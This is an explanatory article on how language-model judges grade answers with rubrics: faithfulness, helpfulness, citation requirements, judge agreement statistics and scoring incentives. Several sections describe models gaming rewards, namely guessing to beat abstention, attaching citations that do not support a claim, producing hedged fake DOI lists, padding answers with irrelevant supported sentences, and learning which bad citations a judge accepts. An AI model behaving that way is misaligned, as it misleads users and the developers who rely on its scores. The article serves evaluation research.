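# Rubrics for Grading Faithfulness and Helpfulness, and the Requirement to Cite Sources for Central Claims

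## Rubrics, faithfulness, helpfulness and citation support

Language models write answers that a program can't grade by simple comparison, such as summaries of long contracts or medical advice, and reading thousands of them by hand is slow and costly. Developers therefore often use a second language model, the judge, to grade each answer against a rubric. The rubric is a set of written instructions that gives the criteria, the score levels or points for each, and the rule for combining them into a result. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the idea to educational measurement.

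A judge that sees only a fluent, confident answer may reward unsupported claims. One remedy is a rubric that requires a supporting citation for each central claim. Whether this works depends on what the judge reads, what it checks and how the rubric combines points into a score.

### What the judge reads and returns

OpenAI's HealthBench, for example, consists of 5,000 health conversations, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, reuses HealthBench's grading prompt. The prompt contains the conversation, ending with the answer being graded, and a single criterion with its points in brackets. The judge returns a short explanation and a true-or-false verdict on whether the answer meets the criterion. If a criterion has several parts, the verdict is true only if the answer meets all of them.

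The prompt also tells the judge to report whether the answer meets the criterion, "and not whether the response is good or not". The judge needs this instruction because some criteria describe mistakes. For example, an answer that recommends a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one meets a criterion worth −8 points.

A program then does the arithmetic. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, an open-source toolkit for this kind of grading, give the usual formula. Each criterion has a weight *w* and a verdict *v*, which is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not:

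score = (sum of *w* × *v* over all criteria) ÷ (sum of the positive weights), held between 0 and 1

An answer that earns 7 of 12 available points scores 0.58. If it also incurs an 8-point penalty, the sum drops below zero and the score becomes 0.

The HealthBench judge is given no source documents, so it can compare an answer only with what the physicians wrote down. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets the judge check an answer against a source by supplying the user's request, a document of up to 32,000 tokens (word pieces) and the answer. One of its prompts tells the judge to label each sentence of the answer as supported, unsupported, contradictory or in need of no source, and to give a reason and, where one exists, an excerpt from the document. Under this prompt's all-must-pass rule, one unsupported or contradictory sentence fails the whole answer.

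Developers use the resulting scores to rank models and to train them. In the follow-up benchmark described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% on answering from a document and the newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%. Each figure is the share of answers that passed, averaged over two judges. In training by reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, the judge's score serves as the reward, and each update makes the better-rewarded kinds of answer more likely. A judge's mistake does more harm in training than in ranking, because the model learns to repeat whatever earned the undeserved score.

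### Faithfulness, truth and helpfulness

Suppose a user asks whether a city's bus lanes cut journey times. The one available source reports that the average trip fell from 42 to 38 minutes. It says nothing about accidents. Four answers come back:

- **Answer A** claims that the lanes cut journey times by 25% and reduced accidents. It cites nothing.
- **Answer B** gives the fall from 42 to 38 minutes and cites the source.
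- **Answer C** is Answer A with the source attached as a citation.
- **Answer D** says only that it cannot tell.

Faithfulness is how well the sources an answer was given, or cites, support its claims. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a test. A statement *s* is attributable to a passage *P* if an ordinary listener would affirm "According to *P*, *s*". The statement is read with whatever its context supplies, such as whom "he" refers to. Answer B passes. An answer that put the fall at about 10% would also pass, since the test allows simple arithmetic and 4 minutes out of 42 is 9.5%. The 25% in Answers A and C fails because the source contradicts it. The remark about accidents fails because the source contains nothing about them, and it would be unsupported even if accidents did fall.

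The journey-time figure is also a central claim, meaning one that would change the answer to the user's question if it were removed or false. The remark about accidents is not central, since the user did not ask about them. To support a claim, a citation must point to a source that exists, that a reader can open, and that states or entails the claim. Answer C meets the first two conditions but not the third.

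Truth is separate from faithfulness. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left truth out of their test and assigned the quality of the source to other measures. If the city timed its buses badly, Answer B is faithful but false. Helpfulness, the degree to which an answer gives the user what the question asked for, is separate from both. Answer A has the form of a helpful reply, a plain yes with a size, but it is neither faithful nor true to the record. An uncited remark that buses run in bus lanes would be true but neither faithful nor helpful. If the source had misprinted the year the lanes opened, an answer that gave only that year would be faithful but false and useless.

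Real systems can give answers that are supported but false. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) introduced GopherCite, which backs each answer with a verbatim quotation. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, human raters found 59.3% of its answers both plausible and supported, but only 22.4% truthful. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Such errors occur partly because hardly any pages say that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so the system has little to quote in support of the true answer.

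Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, found a similar gap in the AI-written overviews that Google shows above its search results. They graded overviews for some 3,500 health questions against the HealthBench criteria and, separately, checked the statements against the pages cited. After correcting for classifier error, they found that the cited pages supported about 57% of the cited statements. An overview's score for accuracy and completeness had no measurable relation to how well its sources supported it (a rank correlation of 0.01, where 1 would be perfect). Both measurements were automated, and noise in either would pull the correlation towards zero, so a weak link may exist, though a strong one looks unlikely.

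Answer D has the opposite problem. It makes no claim about bus lanes that could be false, so a judge that looks only for unsupported claims will pass it, even though the source answers the question. Its coverage, the share of the required information it contains, is zero. TruthfulQA counts the reply "I have no comment" as truthful, and one version of GPT-3 gave that reply to 49% of the questions. Jacovi and colleagues guarded against such answers by judging separately whether an answer addresses the request. One answer that failed said a company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue", when the user had asked for the reasons.

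Cheng and colleagues went further in the part of their benchmark with questions about images, where the judge gives one verdict on whether the answer covers the essential facts and another on whether it contradicts anything known. A single score would have hidden a difference between the models. Gemini 3 Pro did better on coverage (68.4% against 59.9% for GPT-5), while GPT-5 more often avoided contradictions (64.7% against 57.3%).

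### Citations in the answer and evidence for the score

A rubric may require the *answer* to cite sources for its claims, the *judge* to quote evidence for its verdict, or both. The two requirements sound alike, but Hsu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rate, Explain and Cite (REC)*, trained models for both tasks and treated them separately.

A rubric that checks only whether an answer has a citation will fail Answer A and pass Answer C, though both make the same claims. A judge that must find a passage stating the 25% cut will find none and can fail both. The judge needs the source to do this, but not a citation in the answer. Judges that quote evidence, such as the RULERS method, work this way.

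A quotation from the judge doesn't guarantee that it has found the right evidence either. Hsu and colleagues had people check several models' ratings of 50 summaries of customer-service conversations. GPT-4's faithfulness ratings were right 96% of the time, but the passages it cited to support them overlapped poorly with those the human labellers chose, scoring 0.28 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The sample is small, but it suggests that reaching a correct verdict and pointing to the right evidence are different skills.

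Requiring citations in answers predates using language models as judges and began as a way to help human graders. In December 2021, Rashkin and colleagues published their attribution standard, and Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) presented *WebGPT*, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and had to collect references so that people could assess its accuracy without doing their own research. The WebGPT team warned that this gave the model an incentive to pick references that looked convincing rather than fair. GopherCite followed in March 2022, supporting its answers with exact quotations. In June 2023, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) presented the first systematic study of language models as judges. GPT-4 matched human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people matched one another, but it had biases, such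 as favoring whichever answer came first. By 2025, detailed rubrics were widely used in tests such as HealthBench and as training rewards.

### Single scores, scales and checklists

Rubrics differ in how finely they divide the judgement. With a holistic rubric, the grader gives one overall verdict, either a mark for a single answer or a choice between two. Other rubrics use a numbered scale, such as 1 to 5, for each of several qualities. A checklist divides quality into yes/no questions, and the grader either adds up the points or requires the answer to pass every one.

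The finer forms show where an answer went wrong. On the bus-lane question, a holistic mark of 6 out of 10 for Answer A could reflect the wrong percentage, the missing citation or the stray remark about accidents. Numbered scales are also harder to apply, because the judge has to decide where a 3 ends and a 4 begins. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. On the four qualities with ordered levels, it matched the reference level exactly 38–58% of the time and came within one level 85–93% of the time. On the only yes/no criterion, factual accuracy, it was right 87% of the time. One criterion is too few to show that yes/no checks are more reliable in general, and random guessing would also be right more often with two options than with several.

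A check can also be too vague to catch errors. In the Google audit, 93.4% of the overviews graded on HealthBench's general check for factual errors passed it. For 2,065 overviews, the physicians had also named a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of these overviews made such a claim, including some that had passed the general check.

### Measuring agreement with people

Since the rubric shapes the verdicts, anyone who changes it needs to know whether the judge still agrees with people. Agnoli and colleagues labelled 100 statements by hand as supported or not, and compared their labels with those of HallOumi, a classifier that tests statements against documents. Their published totals yield these counts:

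| | HallOumi: supported | HallOumi: not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People: supported** | 51 | 16 | 67 |
| **People: not supported** | 3 | 30 | 33 |
| **Total** | 54 | 46 | 100 |

Each statement can be treated as a one-line answer, with HallOumi as the judge. HallOumi passes 51 of the 67 answers that people found acceptable, a sound-pass rate of 76%. It fails 30 of the 33 answers that people judged flawed, a flaw-catch rate of 91%. It is a strict judge that lets few flawed answers through but also rejects about a quarter of the sound ones.

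Raw agreement is 81%, but some of that is expected by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for. Two graders who passed 54% and 67% of the statements at random would agree on 0.54 × 0.67 + 0.46 × 0.33 = 51% of them. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.81 − 0.51) ÷ (1 − 0.51) = 0.61. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

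Raw agreement can be very misleading when most answers are sound. Jacovi and colleagues found that GPT-4o, when asked for one verdict on the whole answer, agreed with people 84.7% of the time, more often than HallOumi did. It passed 98.8% of the sound answers, but it also passed 93.55% of the flawed ones, catching only about 6% of them. Roughly 87% of the test answers were sound, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed with people just as often. The published rates imply a kappa of only about 0.08. With a sentence-by-sentence prompt, the same model's raw agreement fell to 80.5%, but it caught 68% of the flawed answers and its kappa rose to about 0.4.

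Newer judges still have this problem. Cheng and colleagues report figures for the two judges behind their 2025 document scores. These imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash has a flaw-catch rate of about 49% and a sound-pass rate of 83%, while GPT-5 has rates of about 68% and 73%. Kappa alone would not show this trade-off between the two rates. Kappa also changes with the mix of flawed and sound answers. If only 5 statements in 100 were flawed, HallOumi's kappa would drop to about 0.2 even if its two rates stayed the same.

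Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of items that the judge and the people put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If people rank the four bus-lane answers B, D, A, C, and a judge misled by Answer C's citation ranks them B, C, D, A, they agree on four of the six pairs and disagree on two, so tau is (4 − 2) ÷ 6 = 0.33. Tau ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.

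A judge can rank models correctly while making many errors on single answers, because errors that fall evenly on all the models tend to cancel out in the averages. Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges grade three research systems. Both judges ranked the systems in the same order but agreed on only 78.5% of the individual verdicts (kappa 0.53). That may be good enough for a leaderboard, but individual errors matter more in training, which rewards answers one at a time.

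## How a citation requirement changes the expected score

Training pushes a model towards the kind of answer that scores highest on average. Calculating this average, called the expected score, takes only a few probabilities, whether the answer is a guess, an honest "I don't know" or a cited claim.

### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) starts from tests that give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". On these tests, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. OpenAI's plain-language account of the argument, *Why language models hallucinate*, gives the example of a model asked for a birthday it doesn't know. Guessing "September 10" has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. Searching the web doesn't remove the incentive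 to guess, because guessing still has the higher expected score when the search fails.

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses to real user chats on a 10-point scale. Its rubric gives 5 or 6 to a fair answer with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to one that does not meaningfully help the user. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below an answer with invented facts.

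Their remedy is to tell the model in advance how sure it should be before answering. The instructions state a confidence threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

from answering, which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, 75% means 3 and 90% means 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, which is a slip.) Giving *t* points for abstaining and nothing for an error creates the same incentive.

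The choice of scoring can reverse a ranking. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), an updated version of the argument, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right, 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest. GPT-5-mini has the lower accuracy, but if each correct answer adds a point and each error subtracts one, it scores −5 per hundred questions and o4-mini scores −56.

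The 2026 paper also tested a safeguard on four leading models from different companies. Each model answered twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, this cut accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer watching accuracy alone would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models, with or without a penalty for errors. The models were still overconfident. Without the safeguard, all four scored lower at penalties of 3 and 9 points than they would have by never answering.

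### A judge that cannot see the truth

SimpleQA has an answer key, so its grader can tell a correct guess from an incorrect one, but a judge grading an open-ended answer often has no key. Kalai and colleagues note that language-model judges sometimes mark long, incorrect answers as correct, even in mathematics.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model is 30% sure of a claim. The judge has no sources. It passes true claims 95% of the time and false but fluent ones 80% of the time. Asserting the claim earns, on average,

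0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.845

Suppose also that the rubric gives 0.3 for admitting ignorance. If the judge knew the truth, asserting the claim would also earn 0.3, so the model would gain nothing by guessing. With this judge, guessing nearly triples the score, and even a claim the model knows to be false earns 0.80.

A stated threshold does little to help, because the penalty falls on claims the judge fails, and the judge fails few of the false ones. With a threshold of 75% and a penalty of 3, a claim the model knows to be false still earns 0.80 − 3 × 0.20 = 0.20, against 0 for "I don't know". In general, if the judge passes true claims at rate *a* and false ones at rate *b*, asserting pays whenever

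*p* > (*t* − *b*) ÷ (*a* − *b*)

With this judge, a stated threshold of 90% has the effect of an actual threshold of 67%. A stated threshold below 80% doesn't deter any answers, and one above 95% means a model does best by not answering, even when it is certain. A developer would have to set the threshold within this narrow range, and would need to know the judge's error rates quite precisely to do so.

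Now suppose the rubric gives credit only for claims with a supporting citation, and the judge opens each cited source but wrongly accepts a bad citation 10% of the time. An unsupported claim with a bad citation then has an expected score of 0.1, however fluent it is, which is less than the 0.3 for admitting ignorance.

This result depends on the 0.3 credit for admitting ignorance. If the rubric gave nothing for that, a bad citation would still be worth trying because its expected score is 0.1. The citation requirement therefore can't replace credit for abstaining, but it makes that credit much easier to set. If the judge accepts good citations 90% of the time, any credit between 0.1 and 0.9 makes the model better off citing a source that supports its claim and admitting ignorance when it has none. The exact value determines how sure the model should be that a source supports the claim before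 citing it. At 0.3, citing has the higher expected score if the chance of support is above 25%, and at 0.5 if it is above 50%.

### The reward for finding real support

With a citation requirement, a model's expected score is the judge's pass rate for the kind of citation it gives, here 0.9 if the source supports the claim and 0.1 if it doesn't. Finding real support therefore raises the expected score by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Under the judge without sources, making a true claim instead of a false one raised it by only 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15.

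Statisticians call this difference Youden's *J*, which equals the sound-pass rate plus the flaw-catch rate, minus 1. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives its effect on GRPO, a training method that compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The expected gap between the training signals for good and bad answers is *J* divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If half the answers are bad, the gap is about 0.45 for the judge without sources and 1.6 for the judge of citations. Dividing by the standard deviation offsets some of the weaker judge's disadvantage, but far from all of it. If *J* is zero, the model learns nothing useful from the scores, and if it is negative, training favors the bad answers.

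A judge needn't be very accurate for training to work. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports programming runs in which the grader made errors at set rates. With both error rates at 5%, the best average score on the true tests was 0.892. It was 0.869 with both at 30%, and 0.781 with both at 50%, where *J* is zero. These are peak scores, mostly from single runs. The grader's error rates were also fixed, whereas a model trained against a judge of citations can learn which bad citations the judge tends to accept, so the 10% in the example might rise during training.

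The difference disappears if the rubric only asks for a citation to be present. Good and bad citations then pass equally often, so finding real support adds nothing to the score and the easiest strategy is to attach any source at all. Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* when they changed the instructions to GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model that had no search tool. Under lenient instructions, it tended to give no DOIs (permanent identifiers of published articles). When they demanded exactly three, it produced hedged lists that met the format but were not trustworthy. The experiment changed the prompt, not a training reward, but it shows that a model can meet a demand for citations without having any sources.

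Checking that the source is on the right topic is also not enough. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) separates three checks: whether the link opens, whether the page is relevant and whether it supports the claim. A program can test the link, and a judge assesses relevance and support. In the paper's example, an answer calls the Taylor series, a way of approximating functions, "a finite sum of terms" and cites a calculus textbook. The link opens and the book covers Taylor series, but it defines them as infinite sums, so only the check for support catches the error. Judges make mistakes on both relevance and support, at rates that vary considerably from model to model.

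### One rubric before and after the change

The following rubric for the bus-lane question is worth 10 points. In the "before" version, the judge sees only the question and the answer. In the "after" version, it also reads the source.

| Points | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The answer says whether the lanes cut journey times, and by how much. | The same, but a central claim counts only if it has a supporting citation. |
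| 3 | The answer gives specific facts that appear accurate. | Every central claim has a supporting citation. An answer with no central claims passes only if the sources do not settle the question and the answer says so. |
| 2 | The answer is clear. | The answer is clear. |

If the first judge falls for the fluent figure of 25%, and the second makes no mistakes, the four answers score as follows:

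| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **A:** 25% cut and fewer accidents, no citation | 10 | 2 |
| **B:** 42 to 38 minutes, with the source | 10 | 10 |
| **C:** Answer A with the source attached | 10 | 2 |
| **D:** "I cannot tell" | 2 | 2 |

If the new rubric dropped the word "supporting", Answer C would score 10 again.

The 3-point check needs its second sentence because Answer D, which makes no central claims, would otherwise pass. Here the source answers the question, so Answer D gets only the points for clarity. If the source had contained no journey times, Answer D would have earned 5 points, while an invented figure with an irrelevant citation would have averaged 2.8 (2 points for clarity plus a 10% chance of the other 8). The judge has to read the sources to tell these cases apart. If the model was free to search the whole web, reading the cited pages is not enough, and the judge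 may also have to search before accepting that nothing was available.

The new rubric still gives a wrong answer and an unhelpful one the same score. OpenAI's published guidance for its models, which Kalai and colleagues cite, ranks a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last. Taking off 2 points for any central claim that the source contradicts would produce that order, with Answers A and C scoring 0 and Answer D scoring 2.

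If there is only one source, the judge could manage without a citation. A citation is more useful when the answer might draw on any page on the web, because the model has to find the supporting page and the judge can go straight to it.

### Deciding which claims are central

To find the central claims in an answer, you can first summarize in one sentence how it answers the user's question. A claim is central if you would have to change that sentence were the claim missing or false.

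Answer A can be summarised as "Yes, by 25%". That summary depends on the 25% figure but not on the remark about accidents, so only the figure is central. A claim can also be central without mentioning journey times. If an answer added that roadworks ended the week the lanes opened, that remark would be central because it casts doubt on whether the lanes caused the improvement.

The test works less well for a request such as "summarize this report", which has no one-sentence answer. Developers can instead list in advance the points a good answer should contain. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had two models each draft a list for every question and a third merge the two lists, separating required points from optional ones. *MAD-Fact* (2025) asks several strong models to answer the question and gives more weight to facts that more of them mention.

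Such lists measure coverage, but they can miss the claims that most need a citation. No good reference answer would contain Answer A's 25%, so a list built from reference answers would give it no weight, even though the whole of Answer A depends on it. *MAD-Fact*'s method also assumes that a fact is important if many models mention it, but the models may only share a tendency to include it. *Beyond Precision* (2026) uses separate scores for recall, which measures how well an answer covers the important facts in retrieved documents, and precision, which measures how well evidence supports the claims the answer makes. A rubric needs both, with the one-sentence test applied to the answer's own claims.

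### Why not every sentence

If the score is the share of sentences that are supported, a model can raise it by padding the answer with supported sentences. Answer C could add nine supported sentences about the route and color of the lanes to the one with its false 25% figure and score 90%. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found this weakness in VeriScore, a program that extracts the claims from an answer and checks them against web search results. It gives credit for supported claims even if they are irrelevant or repeated. For methods that produce long answers, filtering out irrelevant claims lowered the share of supported claims by 4–7 percentage points on biographies and by 11–15 on a second set of prompts.

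Requiring every citation to pass stops padding, but it also means that one mistake by the judge can fail a sound answer. If the judge accepts each good citation 90% of the time and its errors are independent, a sound answer passes 73% of the time with three citations and 12% of the time with twenty. Real errors tend to cluster, so the drop would probably be less steep, but long answers would still be wrongly failed most often. A model could learn to write short answers just to avoid being wrongly failed.

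Limiting the requirement to central claims reduces both problems but leaves some errors unpenalized. Under the new rubric, Answer A loses no points for the claim about accidents. A check for contradictions wouldn't catch it either, because the source doesn't mention accidents. Where a side claim could do harm, as in medical advice, the rubric should treat it as central even if the user didn't ask about it.

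### Claims that have no source

Under the requirement, a true claim without a source scores the same as a false one. A model that is 99% sure of a claim but can't find a published source for it gets the same 0.1 for asserting it with a bad citation as a model that is guessing. This is the rule's main loss of helpfulness, and it is greatest for recent events, local knowledge and anything behind a paywall. A rubric can reduce the loss by giving partial credit to a claim that the answer marks as unsourced. That credit has to stay below the credit for a supported claim, and if it exceeds the credit for admitting ignorance, a model can again score higher by guessing.

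The number of claims without a source also depends on where the judge looks. When *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, the article supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. The ranking of the methods also changed. A rubric should therefore name the sources that count, or two judges may disagree about the same claim even if both read their sources correctly.

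A citation requirement needs an exemption for common knowledge, because citing a source for the claim that Paris is in France helps nobody. The exemption should be narrow, because a fluent falsehood can sound like common knowledge. In one of their prompts for FACTS Grounding, Jacovi and colleagues exempt opinions, greetings, questions and disclaimers from needing a source. For everything else, they instruct the judge not to use world knowledge "unless it is truly trivial". A rubric could exempt only facts that no reader would think of looking up.

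When a writer draws an inference, the premises should be cited. For example, an answer that reports a fall of "about 10%" from 42 to 38 minutes only needs to cite a source for the two times. An inference may also draw on several passages, since the same FACTS prompt lets the judge combine excerpts as long as the evidence fully entails the sentence. One city's figures don't establish that "bus lanes would work in other cities too". An answer may offer this as an opinion, but if the user asked about other cities, it is a central claim that the source doesn't support.

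### Joining faithfulness to helpfulness

A model can satisfy a citation rule by saying very little, so the rubric also has to reward coverage. Let *G* be 1 if every claim that needs support has it and 0 otherwise, and let *C* be the share of the required points that the answer covers, whether or not they have support. There are three common ways to combine them:

- **A gate** multiplies the two, *G* × *C*, so one unsupported claim reduces the score to zero.
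- **A weighted sum** adds them, for example 0.5*G* + 0.5*C*.
- **Two stages** first rule out answers that do not address the request, then pass or fail the rest on *G* alone.

For a question that calls for five points, the rules give these scores:

| Answer | Gate | Weighted sum | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five points, all supported | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Five points, one unsupported | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
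| Three points, all supported | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1, if three points are enough to address the request |
| "I cannot tell" | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The weighted sum gives a refusal the same score as a full answer with one unsupported claim. The two-stage rule gives the three-point answer full marks, so adding more cannot raise its score.

The rules also differ in how sure a model should be before it adds a claim. For the answer with three supported points and a possible fourth, adding the fourth under the gate raises the expected score if the chance that it has support is above 75%, since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, the score without it. Under the weighted sum, the threshold is 80%. Under the two-stage rule, any chance below 100% lowers the expected score, because the answer already has full marks.

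By this calculation, the gate is slightly more encouraging than the sum, which seems to contradict the usual complaint that gates make models say less. But after the first unsupported claim, the gate gives the answer a zero whatever else it contains, while each further point still adds 0.1 under the sum. Wang and colleagues argue for the sum on these grounds, and the low starting quality of their models strengthens the argument. Before training, their smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gave fully supported answers only 21% of the time. A gate would have given the other 79% a zero, so training could not have distinguished the thorough ones from the empty ones.

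The sum is weak because it gives credit for those later points even if they have no support either. Counting only supported points towards *C*, as the "after" rubric does for the bus lanes, would remove the incentive to add unsupported ones. Wang and colleagues used a coverage score that gives up to 0.8 for the required points and counts optional points only once the required ones are complete. They also gave a fixed penalty to answers too short to judge, which stops a model from earning the 0.5 by saying almost nothing. In their training runs, the best balance came from a sum of 0.5 for support, 0.4 for coverage and 0.1 for being preferred to an answer the model wrote before this training.

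FACTS Grounding, the document benchmark described earlier, grades answers in two stages. In the original version, three judge models decided whether each answer addressed the request, and an answer was ineligible only if all three judged that it didn't. Ineligible answers counted as inaccurate, which lowered the models' scores by 1–5 percentage points and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. The benchmark uses several judges partly because models rated their own answers about 3% higher than other models' answers. Cheng and colleagues describe a second version, which keeps the same questions and two stages but uses two newer judges. An answer counts as accurate only if it passes both stages, so their order doesn't affect the final score.

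The first stage was the less reliable part of the original. In Jacovi and colleagues' test on 450 answers with human labels, the three judges were right 67–70% of the time. The published error rates imply that two thirds of the answers belonged to one class, so a judge that always chose that class would have been right 67% of the time. Requiring all three judges to agree before rejecting an answer protected good answers, but it probably also let many evasive ones through.

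FACTS Grounding can reasonably fail every refusal because its requests were chosen to be answerable from the document. A system that searches the web will get some questions that its sources don't answer. For those questions, the first stage has to accept an answer that says so, or the model will again score better by guessing.

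## Experiments that reword or renumber the same criteria

Suppose a rubric scores the bus-lane answers for support from 1 to 5, where 5 means that the source backs every central claim. Reversing the scale so that 1 is best, listing the levels in a different order, or rewording the requirement doesn't change what counts as a good answer. A judge that follows the rubric's meaning should therefore give each answer an equivalent grade after any of these edits. In practice, the edits do affect grades, though less than changes to what the rubric requires.

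### Rerun noise

When a judge grades the same answers again with the same prompt and rubric, some of its scores change. Rerun noise is the share of scores that change. Developers try to remove it by setting the judge's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each word, to zero, but some noise remains. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, ran seven judges at temperature zero and found that between 2% and 36% of scores changed on a rerun, depending on the judge and the benchmark. The highest figures come from a ten-point scale, which gives a judge more neighboring scores to switch between.

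Interpreting a wording effect requires knowing how often a judge's scores change when the same wording is rerun. If a new wording changes 20% of the scores and a rerun changes 2%, the wording probably caused most of the difference. If a rerun changes 18%, the wording may have had almost no effect.

Random variation between runs and wording effects also need different remedies. Averaging several runs reduces the random variation, but a judge that favours high numbers will still favour them every time it uses the same rubric.

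### Turning the scale upside down

Kim and colleagues used the rerun baseline to test whether judges follow the descriptions in a rubric or the numbers attached to them. Each judge graded every answer three times: twice with the normal rubric and once with a rubric whose numbers ran the other way, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent". The rest of the prompt stayed the same. They then converted the reversed scores back:

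converted score = (lowest score + highest score) − reversed score

On a scale from 1 to 5, this is 6 minus the reversed score, so a 2 becomes a 4. On a scale from 1 to 10, it is 11 minus the reversed score. The measure of interest is the disagreement that the reversal adds to the rerun noise:

excess disagreement = (share of scores that match on a rerun) − (share that match after the reversal)

The judges were four open models and three OpenAI models. The five benchmarks were SummEval (summaries), BiGGen-Bench (general tasks, with a separate rubric for each question), MT-Bench (chat), JudgeBench (questions with an objectively correct answer) and RewardBench (a mix of helpfulness and safety).

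Disagreement was higher after the reversal than on a rerun in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and equal in the other, gpt-5.4 on JudgeBench. In 30 combinations, the excess over the rerun was above 2 percentage points, the level that Kim and colleagues treat as large enough to matter. In 25 of these, the 95% confidence interval also lay above zero. Qwen3.5-122B had a larger excess than the smaller Qwen3.5-27B on four of the five benchmarks.

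The results for four of the judges on SummEval show why the baseline is necessary:

| Judge | Scores changed on a rerun | Scores changed after the reversal | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma-4-31B** | 2% | 19% | 17 points |
| **gpt-5.4** | 14% | 18% | 4 points |
| **gpt-oss-120B** | 22% | 30% | 8 points |
| **gpt-4o-mini** | 10% | 35% | 25 points |

Gemma-4-31B ranks second of the seven judges by raw agreement between the two directions, almost level with gpt-5.4. But Gemma-4-31B nearly always repeats its own scores when the rubric stays the same, so the reversal must account for most of its 19% disagreement, and it ranks sixth by excess disagreement. On MT-Bench, it had both the highest raw agreement of all the judges and the largest excess disagreement.

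The subtraction is only an estimate. It doesn't show which scores changed because of the numbering, and its result depends on which version of the rubric is rerun. On one subset of SummEval, gpt-4o-mini gave the same score on a rerun 90% of the time with the normal rubric and 87% with the reversed one, but its scores matched across the two rubrics only 65% of the time. Using the average of the two rerun rates instead of the normal rubric's rate lowers the excess from 25 points to 23, which doesn't change the conclusion.

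Criteria that a judge can check against a source were mostly the steadiest. On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their smallest excess on consistency, which is whether a summary's claims follow from the source document, and their largest on coherence or relevance. On BiGGen-Bench, grounding was the least affected capability, with an average excess of 4 points. But gpt-5.4 had its largest SummEval excess, 9 points, on consistency, and safety criteria were among the most affected even though they are fairly explicit. Kim and colleagues therefore offer the source's role in steadying scores as a hypothesis. Testing it would require rewriting the criteria while keeping the tasks the same.

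They also tried averaging the normal score with the converted score from the reversed scale. This average agreed with human ratings better than a single normal run did in 13 of 14 cases. But averaging any two runs reduces noise, so a fairer comparison is with the average of two runs in the same direction. In 20 such comparisons, the mixed average never clearly beat both the average of two normal runs and the average of two reversed runs. With Gemma-4-31B on RewardBench, it was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than two normal runs but only 0.2 points more accurate than two reversed ones. If opposite biases had canceled out, the mixed average should have beaten both. It seems more likely that the reversed scale happened to suit that judge.

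### The order and labels of the levels

Rubric writers also make arbitrary choices about how to order and label the levels of a scale. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) listed the five levels from 5 down to 1 or in random order, or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. Compared with the usual list from 1 to 5, these edits changed 16–28% of GPT-4o's scores and 28–46% of those from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. The edits may not account for all of these changes, because the paper doesn't report how often scores change when the same prompt is rerun. In Kim and colleagues' experiments on BiGGen-Bench, which Li, Dou and colleagues also used, 19% of gpt-5-mini's scores changed between runs with the same rubric.

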